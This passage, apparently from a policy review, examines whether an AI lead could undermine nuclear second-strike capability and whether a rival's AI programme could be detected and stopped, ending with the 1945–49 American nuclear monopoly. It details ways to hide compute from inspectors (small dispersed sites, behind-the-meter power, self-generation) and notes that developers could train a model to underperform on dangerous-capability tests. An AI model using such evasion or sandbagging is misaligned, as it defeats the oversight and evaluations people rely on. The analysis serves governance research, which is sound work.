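First, the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An AI system therefore needs a rule for deciding which data to ignore, but it cannot get a fully reliable rule from the data, because any evidence about which data are reliable might also be false.

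The second is that combining data can take too much computation. Suppose three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, but nobody knows which signals come from the same object. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them. A good program would not have to check them all, but no known method can quickly solve the hardest problems of this kind as the number of signals grows. More sensors can rule out mistakes, but they also add signals to match.

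Lin points out that this result applies to the worst cases. A military might never face one, and an approximate answer often takes much less computation. These are good reasons to expect AI to help in an ordinary battle. They apply less to a disarming strike, because the defender can use decoys to make the problem harder, and an approximate answer that misses one submarine in twenty could be disastrous.

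Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. That side knows its own forces and can test countermeasures against them, while the attacker has to guess. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to confuse an enemy. This kind of response has precedents. Missile designers answered early missile defences with multiple warheads and decoys, and air forces answered radar by jamming it and flying low.

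Geist shows why software cannot guarantee the right answer, but not how often it would be wrong. Winter-Levy agrees that the technical problems are very hard, but is not sure they are impossible for an extremely advanced AI to solve.

### How a large lead might change the costs

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today. Pimpale thinks the main reason is cost, which AI could change. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can always overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while a less advanced rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defender could outbuild the attacker.

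A leader with cheap engineering could build several large systems at once. Radar satellites would search for the wakes of submarines, and lasers in orbit might detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space would target any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. A government might then be more willing to consider a first strike.

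In his longer analysis, he argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest kind, because mobile launchers would be in their garages, bombers on their airfields and only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while leaders might need more than 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

This plan could work even if no single stage were perfect. Suppose the target country has 300 missiles and the strike destroys 95% of them, leaving 15. If the attacker's missile defences had a 90% chance of stopping each one, they would stop all 15 about a fifth of the time. If both figures rose to 99%, three missiles would survive the strike and the defences would have a 97% chance of stopping them all. The defences would still need to be extraordinarily good, but stopping the surviving missiles would be much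 easier than stopping a full attack.

Pimpale's figures leave it unclear whether AI would make such systems cheap enough. He expects AI to cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, development and administration make up 50–70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by a factor of three to five. This may be possible, because some expensive components are made from cheap parts. A device that helps a satellite work out its orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

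A tenfold cost cut would also only reduce the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the price of the missile it has to stop. Reaching the $100,000 interceptor in the favourable example would take a hundredfold cut. A leader with a much larger economy might be able to pay the difference.

Another disadvantage of orbiting interceptors is that most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, the constellation of about 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop roughly 60 such missiles launched at the same time from one place, and fewer if the missiles were faster.

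Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to make a disarming strike possible. He is most uncertain about manufacturing, because factories depend on practical knowledge that is hard to automate. The defender would also see much of the construction. It could build more missiles, sabotage the leading country's AI or try to negotiate. However, if the leading country's AI were much better, it might respond faster than the defender could adapt.

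The lead would therefore have to last for years. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so China could probably use AI to make its own countermeasures cheaper. Russia has far less capacity to develop AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent but might eventually wear down Russia and the smaller nuclear powers.

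### Why speed matters

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think second-strike capability will probably survive. Their confidence depends on how fast a country can turn AI progress into a military advantage compared with how fast its rivals can adapt. If the rivals adapt more slowly, they may be vulnerable for a time.

Something similar happened during the Cold War. For parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. But the American advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

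A very fast takeoff in AI capabilities is a major source of uncertainty. In an OpenAI thought experiment, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Shipbuilders would have designed those submarines to hide from much less advanced sensors.

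Rivals could watch the leading state fill the ocean with sensors or launch thousands of satellites, but they might not notice if it developed better software for analysing data it already had. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a software breakthrough could create a more dangerous gap. Even then, the leading state's armed forces would need time to test the system and plan an attack, and its political leaders would have to trust the result.

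### How much certainty a leader would need

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike, because a single nuclear weapon that got through could do intolerable damage. A president would have to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on an AI system to have found every target. The United States did not launch such an attack even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

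The certainty a leader needs before striking depends on how they value the outcomes. If retaliation would be 50 times as bad as dominance would be good, a strike makes sense only if the chance of success is above 98%. If retaliation would be four times as bad, the threshold falls to 80%. This calculation leaves out deaths in the target country, which many leaders would also count heavily against attacking.

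Strategists disagree about whether a partly successful strike would achieve much. Most academics think destroying 90% of China's or Russia's nuclear weapons would make little difference, because the rest could still devastate the United States. China has about 600 warheads, so 60 would remain. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think a country's threats are more believable if it can limit the damage it would suffer.

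AI might therefore help a leader coerce a rival even if it did not make a splendid first strike possible. If the leader seemed better able to survive a nuclear war, the rival might give way in a dispute it would otherwise have risked fighting over. But the rival could refuse to back down, and the leader would then have to decide whether to risk losing several cities.

Governments may also differ in how much damage they would accept. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war might accept more. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that automation could make rulers less careful with civilian lives, because their economy and army would depend less on people.

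### Fear of an attack that might never work

Deterrence can become less stable even if nobody gains a reliable first strike. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 points if its enemy strikes first, 80 if it strikes first, and none if neither strikes. It should strike only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the enemy is about to attack. If better AI lets it destroy more of the enemy's weapons, and so reduces its loss from striking first to 30 points, the threshold falls to 30%. The country still expects terrible damage if it strikes first, but it has much more reason to do so in a crisis.

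Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is more likely than a planned attempt at domination to cause a nuclear war. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, which may differ from what it can do. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that can reliably locate submarines could make a state less confident that it can retaliate.

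Governments would try to restore that confidence, sometimes in dangerous ways. They might let more officers order a launch, prepare to fire as soon as they detected an attack, or build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically. Goldstein and Salib note that a desperate country could even threaten to detonate a large stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Each measure would make retaliation harder to prevent but raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

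Horowitz (2026) suggests that countries more confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. An AI leader that threatens a rival's deterrent might therefore push that rival to automate dangerous decisions. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), every nuclear power, not just the targeted rival, would have to assume that its own weapons had become more vulnerable, so an American system designed to find Chinese submarines could also alarm Russia.

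Even a small annual risk of nuclear war would accumulate over a long hegemony. If these measures created a 1% risk each year, the risk over 30 years would be about 26%. A government might keep its military advantage throughout that period and still have made its country less safe.

### What a leader could still control

Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the issue. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has not been able to dictate to Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

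The leading country would have more freedom to act where its rival's survival was not at stake. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk a nuclear war over it. They expect a country that wins the AI race to become much better at fighting proxy wars. If China won, for example, the United States could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

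Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a government with AI dominance could offer them protection, arm them or threaten them. AI could also help it defeat their armies, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Governing these countries would be harder, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger argues that foreign propaganda written by AI might make people resist more strongly.

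Nuclear weapons also give a follower little protection against economic exclusion, because it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the leader's refusal to sell it chips or let it use the best AI models. The leader could offer those benefits to other countries in return for adopting its technical standards or limiting their trade with the follower. Those countries would have less reason to agree if the follower sold them systems that were nearly as good and much cheaper.

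Pimpale thinks a leader might also demand access to the follower's natural resources and markets, or a far larger share of the resources in space. He expects the follower to accept harsh terms because later ones would be worse. His argument assumes the leader will eventually be able to overcome the follower's deterrent. A follower confident that it could always retaliate would have much less reason to accept such terms.

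*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower approach, in which the leading country makes many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, while its economy grows far larger than its rival's. The essay's precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the cost of competing with the United States. But the leading country could easily misjudge which demand would provoke a nuclear response. The Soviet collapse also did not give the United States lasting control, since Russia kept the nuclear weapons and later resumed the rivalry.

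A leader in this position could set the rules for much of the world while its rival remained outside them, as the United States did among the non-communist countries after 1945. The rival could also keep developing AI, because its nuclear weapons would make an open attack on its data centres extremely dangerous.

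## Whether a rival's AI programme could be watched and stopped indefinitely

To keep a rival from ever catching up, a dominant government would have to find each forbidden AI project, recognise it in time, and stop it without unacceptable consequences. A failure at any stage could let the rival catch up. Spies might find a data centre but not learn what its chips were doing, or they might learn this and leave the government with no way to stop the project short of bombing a nuclear-armed country.

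Most research on monitoring AI assumes that governments have signed an agreement and will let inspectors in. A dominant government that imposed limits on an unwilling rival would have much less access, so the monitoring described in this research is roughly the best it could hope for.

### What a project gives away

Chip production is the easiest part of an AI programme to watch. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for now, because nobody can yet build a factory for advanced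 AI chips in secret. But inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count the chips Chinese factories make. Estimates of China's total computing power vary so widely that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* urges Washington to gather more information from cloud companies.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. It has located the buildings for only 15% of them, partly because it looked only for very large sites. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, but might leave about a million unaccounted for.

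Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 MW of electricity, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with the computing power of 1,000 H100s has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with the computing power of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

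Electricity use can expose even smaller sites. A group of 16 H100s uses about 26 kW including cooling, roughly as much as 20 American homes (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). It runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. Power companies have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year, at as many as 4,000 sites. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

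A careful evader would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or office that already used at least five times as much power as they would. Developers can also divide a training run among many small sites that exchange results only occasionally, so their network traffic need not stand out. Dividing the run avoids a conspicuous data centre but gives inspectors more sites to find. Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. In one place they would use 32 MW, and only about fifty American industrial sites are large enough to conceal that. In groups of 16, they would need 1,250 sites. If 300,000 buildings could each hide one group, inspectors visiting buildings at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group after about 720 visits.

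Detecting AI data centres by their electricity use depends on honest data from the rival's power companies and a right to enter its buildings. It also misses sites that generate their own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which is within the output range of the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers.

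People may be the best source of information about small projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that whistleblowers, and records of who has handled each chip, could still expose a project spread over many sites. When researchers stop publishing, that can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, and concluded that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. Once AI does most AI research, though, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to expose it.

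### How much a rival could hide

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a government more likely to hide data centres underground or in disguised industrial buildings than on the seabed. They examine a plan to run 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. Power and cooling would be manageable, but technicians could not easily reach broken equipment, and large training runs can be interrupted often. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Other governments might also notice the construction, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

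Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They rely on public information, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group also estimated how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. According to a reader's comment that quotes the estimate, on a post about the scenario called *Additional research for Plan A*, China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American enforcement were competent. Applied to the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI has counted, those shares would be about 20,000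 to 280,000 chips. The commenter's median is higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario assumes a much larger world stock by then.

Supporters of the plan reply that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). This is reassuring if the danger is a rival getting ahead, but less so if a rival needs only to reach a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to design a particular weapon, because a slow project could get there eventually.

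### A target that keeps shrinking

The number of chips a project needs for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. Parshall uses a rate of threefold a year for recent progress. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Sytsma estimates that efficiency doubles every six months, or fourfold a year, which would reduce the need to about 100 chips. Parshall assumes that under a treaty restricting research, the number would fall only 1.5-fold a year, to about 13,000 after five years.

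The table shows how many years it would take before a project that needs 100,000 chips today could run on smaller numbers of the same chips.

| Chips needed | Falling 1.5-fold a year | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 16 | 21.6 years | 8.0 years | 6.3 years |

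At the threefold rate, satellites would start to miss the project after about two years. Chips are also improving, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a 1.6-fold annual gain in computing power per watt. If both trends continued for five years, a project that uses 130 MW today could run on about 50 kW, which is about what 40 American homes use.

Inspections would become much less effective too. In the example of 300,000 possible hosts, a project with 400 chips would need only 25 sites, and inspectors would have to visit about 34,000 buildings, instead of 720, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is slightly more than the number of workplace safety inspections the American government carries out each year, so a determined government could do it at home, but it would be much harder to do in China.

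The dominant government would also have less time to react if training needed less compute. If the requirement fell ninefold, a training run that takes 20,000 H100s two years today could take them about 80 days.

A regime built on counting chips would therefore have to keep lowering its limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, already limits unmonitored clusters to about 16 H100s, and acknowledges that gathering chips into monitored sites gets harder as the limit falls. After eight years at the threefold rate, the project in the table would fit within that limit, and inspectors might have to monitor ordinary gaming computers.

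A leader could slow the discovery of more efficient AI methods by restricting research everywhere, including at home. But a leader that relies on its own research to stay ahead will keep finding such methods, and some will leak. The faster it advances, the sooner a small hidden project could match what the leader's largest data centres do today.

The leader might be able to tolerate some of these projects, because a rival with 400 chips could not automate an economy or an army. Permanent dominance would be easier to enforce if a rival needed large numbers of chips to challenge it than if a rival could design a decisive weapon with one capable model.

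### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Even when inspectors can see a data centre, they may not know what it is used for. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Software that plans deliveries can also plan military supply routes, and drones that inspect crops can also scout a battlefield.

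To check what an AI system was for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it. This access could also expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections are less intrusive because nuclear technology is a small part of the economy, and a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would fail.

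Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, is more hopeful, concluding that with preparation, governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to the level of those they have already handled with nuclear weapons. His argument applies especially to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it weakens if fewer chips are needed.

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military systems look different from civilian ones, for example by giving them separate hardware and networks. They compare this to rockets. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s they kept missiles in underground silos and launched satellites from open pads. A cartel could help rivals who both wanted to limit military AI, but it would do little for a leader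 trying to stop a rival's whole programme, because the rival would have a strong incentive to call its most powerful systems civilian.

### Checks built into the chips

Special hardware might let a government prove that it was following the rules without revealing its secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything that entered or left the chip. It could produce a signed statement that, for example, a model had used less than a certain amount of compute, without giving the exact figure. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret signing key and could permanently disable the chip.

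The devices could also enforce rules, such as one government's veto over another's largest training runs. To keep the rules current, the devices could stop working unless their owners installed an approved update every few months.

Engineers have not yet built a protective case for a chip that can reliably withstand tampering by a government with the chip in its own laboratory and plenty of time. They also need ways to verify work that is spread across thousands of chips, and each country would need to check that nobody had hidden a flaw in the hardware during design or manufacture. Some rules would be hard to enforce even with perfect hardware. Developers could train a model to do badly on a test for a dangerous ability, so that it appeared to lack that ability. If someone uses an AI system to search a computer network for weaknesses, monitoring the chip cannot reveal whether they want to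 repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

Petrie and colleagues expect the technology to take several years to develop. The draft treaty expresses optimism that governments could add security measures to existing chips within one or two years, provided they already knew where the chips were. Hidden chips would lack these measures, and a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing chips without them.

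Petrie and colleagues also use a simple model of when countries would keep an agreement. The agreement would be stable if a cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, each side saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and neither valued victory at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance. If defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating at those limits is worth about the same as complying (75% × 90% × 1.5 is about 1.01). At the same odds, a government that valued dominance at twice the existing balance would break the agreement, because cheating would be worth 1.35 times as much as complying.

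### What enforcement has achieved

A leader that found a forbidden project could deny it chips, impose sanctions, sabotage it or attack it. Denying chips carries the least risk of war, but export controls have slowed China's chipmaking much more than its development of AI models, and some restricted chips still get through. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that Chinese officials had approved plans for data centres with over 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. Broader sanctions would also hurt the leader, since China could retaliate by withholding minerals that foreign chipmakers need.

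Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, found that inexpensive attacks could disable leading data centres for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. To stop a programme indefinitely, a dominant government would have to repeat such attacks each time the rival recovered. A programme spread over hundreds of small sites would also offer no single target.

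The campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons is the best evidence of what long-term enforcement can do. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have these weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Many countries never tried to get them. American pressure helped to stop South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for protection, but the United States had much less influence over Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

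Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors missed it even though they regularly visited a site where much of the work took place. They uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to give them far more access. Inspections and sanctions then kept Iraq from rebuilding it. But American leaders did not believe these measures had worked, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed.

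By 1992, inspectors had evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, but nobody stopped it from building a nuclear bomb. The United States considered bombing the country's main nuclear site in 1994, but an attack could have started a war that devastated Seoul, so it accepted a deal that froze the reactor instead. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

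Enforcement delayed Iran for much longer. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of its centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. A 2015 agreement extended the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks did great damage, but inspectors afterwards could not verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

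Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them, but China and Russia could retaliate with theirs if their AI programmes were attacked. Nuclear inspectors have also been able to look for much the same things for decades. A simple plutonium bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945, whereas an AI project that needs a visible data centre today may need only a small room in ten years.

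### The US National Project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" scenario in which the US government takes increasing control of AI development at home, holds back other countries' programmes and races to build AI far more capable than human experts. It may then use a decisive strategic advantage to stop everyone else's AI development. Barnett and Scher think the government may well try this but consider it far too dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

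They list seven ways the project could fail. China could overtake the United States, or terrorists could obtain dangerous AI. Fear of the project could cause a war. Progress could stall because the country had too little compute or automated research brought smaller gains than expected. Developers could lose control of their AI. Even if they kept control, superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, or rivals might sabotage the effort to turn it into a decisive advantage. Finally, a small group could use AI to seize power, or the measures needed to secure the world could prove too invasive to be politically acceptable.

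If every country protected its AI well enough to prevent theft, each would also find it harder to monitor the others. Barnett and Scher therefore treat the risk of secret projects and how long a country would need to complete one as open questions.

A successful project would still have to police the world afterwards. They ask how little the United States could interfere in other countries and still keep the world stable. They mention AI surveillance as one possibility, but suggest the government could leave the question to its superintelligent AI.

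### Whether better AI would help the watcher

Superior AI would help a leading government search data it already had, for example by comparing satellite images, shipping records and electricity use across a whole country. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. If a search program wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have over 9,000 false alarms to check. An error rate of 0.1% would leave fewer than 1,000.

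As with hidden nuclear weapons, better analysis cannot make up for missing data. If 16 chips sit in the basement of a factory with its own power supply, satellite images may not show them. To find them, the leader would need a spy, an inspector or access to the factory's computers. Better AI could help the leader break into those computers, but the rival could keep the most sensitive ones off any network. The rival could also use AI to invent innocent explanations for its purchases or, as AI Frontiers suggests, to spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

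*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a similar contest between hiding and detecting secret nuclear programmes. In some of its simulations, AI improves concealment rapidly while detection improves in occasional steps, so inspectors become less and less sure what they are missing. The result depends on these assumed rates of improvement. A leader with much better AI than its rival might improve detection faster, though the rival would still know where its own project was.

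### The cost of watching forever

Monitoring could be cheap if the rival cooperated. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial hardware cost at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. It also proposes that each side build data centres in third countries, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China, so that if the deal failed, the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

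Without cooperation, the watched country would have to admit foreign inspectors under threat or live with permanent spying and sabotage. It would also lose much of the economic benefit of AI. Its government could tell its people that a foreign power was keeping them poor, and would have a lasting reason to cheat.

The leader would have to watch its allies and its own citizens too, since anyone with enough chips could run a forbidden project. Barnett and Scher warn that central control of compute creates a serious risk of authoritarian rule. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several major states should have to approve the rules in each chip, so that no single government could abuse them. A hegemon might prefer to be the only one approving updates to those rules. It could then shut down another country's AI by withholding the next update, which would give that country a strong reason to make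 its own chips.

Each new government in the leading country would also have to keep paying for enforcement and accept the risk of war. The United States and its allies contained Iraq for 12 years with sanctions, inspections and air patrols. Iraq had less than a tenth of America's population and no nuclear weapons, but the United States still gave up on containment and invaded.

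## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Most of its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too, though they disagreed about when. They tried or discussed most of the options open to a government leading in AI today, including a settlement, preventive war, threats, secrecy and a race to build a better weapon.

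### How many bombs there were

The monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945 and nine a year later, according to figures the Department of Energy (1993) released after the Cold War. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers that rise similarly.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
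|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The US armed forces' first joint plan for war with the Soviet Union, drawn up in 1946, called for 196 atomic bombs on 20 cities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. That was more than twenty times the number in stock. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, the historian Holloway writes. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not have a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition.

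Few Americans knew this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of his speech. Secrecy may have made the arsenal more frightening to Moscow, but it also let American politicians overestimate its strength.

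### Guessing when the monopoly would end

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to never. *How Long Until Armageddon?* by the historian Gordin collects many of them.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace |
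| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years, possibly more than 20 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest date the CIA had forecast and almost four years before the date it considered most probable. According to a history published by the CIA, the agency had repeated its forecast five days before the test. The National Security Archive found that the agency repeated it again three weeks after the test, just before President Truman announced that the monopoly was over.

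Groves knew more than anyone about building a bomb, but his estimates of how long the Soviets would need were among the worst. He thought the physics was fairly easy and the industry very hard. He was right that shortages of uranium and equipment would slow the Soviet programme, but he did not foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them. Stalin took factories from occupied Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. The physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought highly of them. Gordin argues that their forecasts were more accurate because they were about physics, which terror could not speed up as it could the rest of the work.

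Forecasters meant different things by the Soviet Union "having the bomb". Some meant a first test, while others meant a usable stockpile or aircraft that could reach America. "Five years" was a common forecast in 1945 and was still common in 1948, when only two years of the original five remained.

The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and its analysts made poor use of the evidence they did have. In July 1949 they knew of a Soviet plant that appeared able to extract plutonium. In an estimate that the National Security Archive has since published, they reasoned that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any material to process in it, and they kept their forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

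### Uranium, secrecy and spies

The United States and its partners had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. This slowed the Soviet programme considerably. In the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was "seriously disturbed" by the lack of progress, according to an American intelligence report in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

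Few people had looked for uranium before the war, because it had little use except as a yellow pigment. Once governments looked, they found it was fairly common, and Soviet prospectors found some in Central Asia. The Americans had controlled nearly all the known uranium, but a much smaller share of what was in the ground.

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the American design, and Stalin told his scientists to copy it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If so, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spies, still earlier than the CIA thought most likely.

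The American government also gave information away. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked and how the project had developed it. Groves supported publication because he thought the report would define what scientists could safely discuss and would be of little use to Moscow. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes one especially damaging slip. The first edition mentioned that American reactors had unexpectedly been "poisoned" by the products of their own reactions. Groves cut this from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two could see what he wanted to hide.

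Soviet leaders also practised deception. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that his country already had the secret of the bomb, almost two years before it did. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, its leaders did not announce it. Gordin thinks the hint and the silence were both meant to discourage an American attack until the Soviet Union had enough bombs to retaliate.

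### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed, each side could seize the plants on its own territory and neither would have a large head start.

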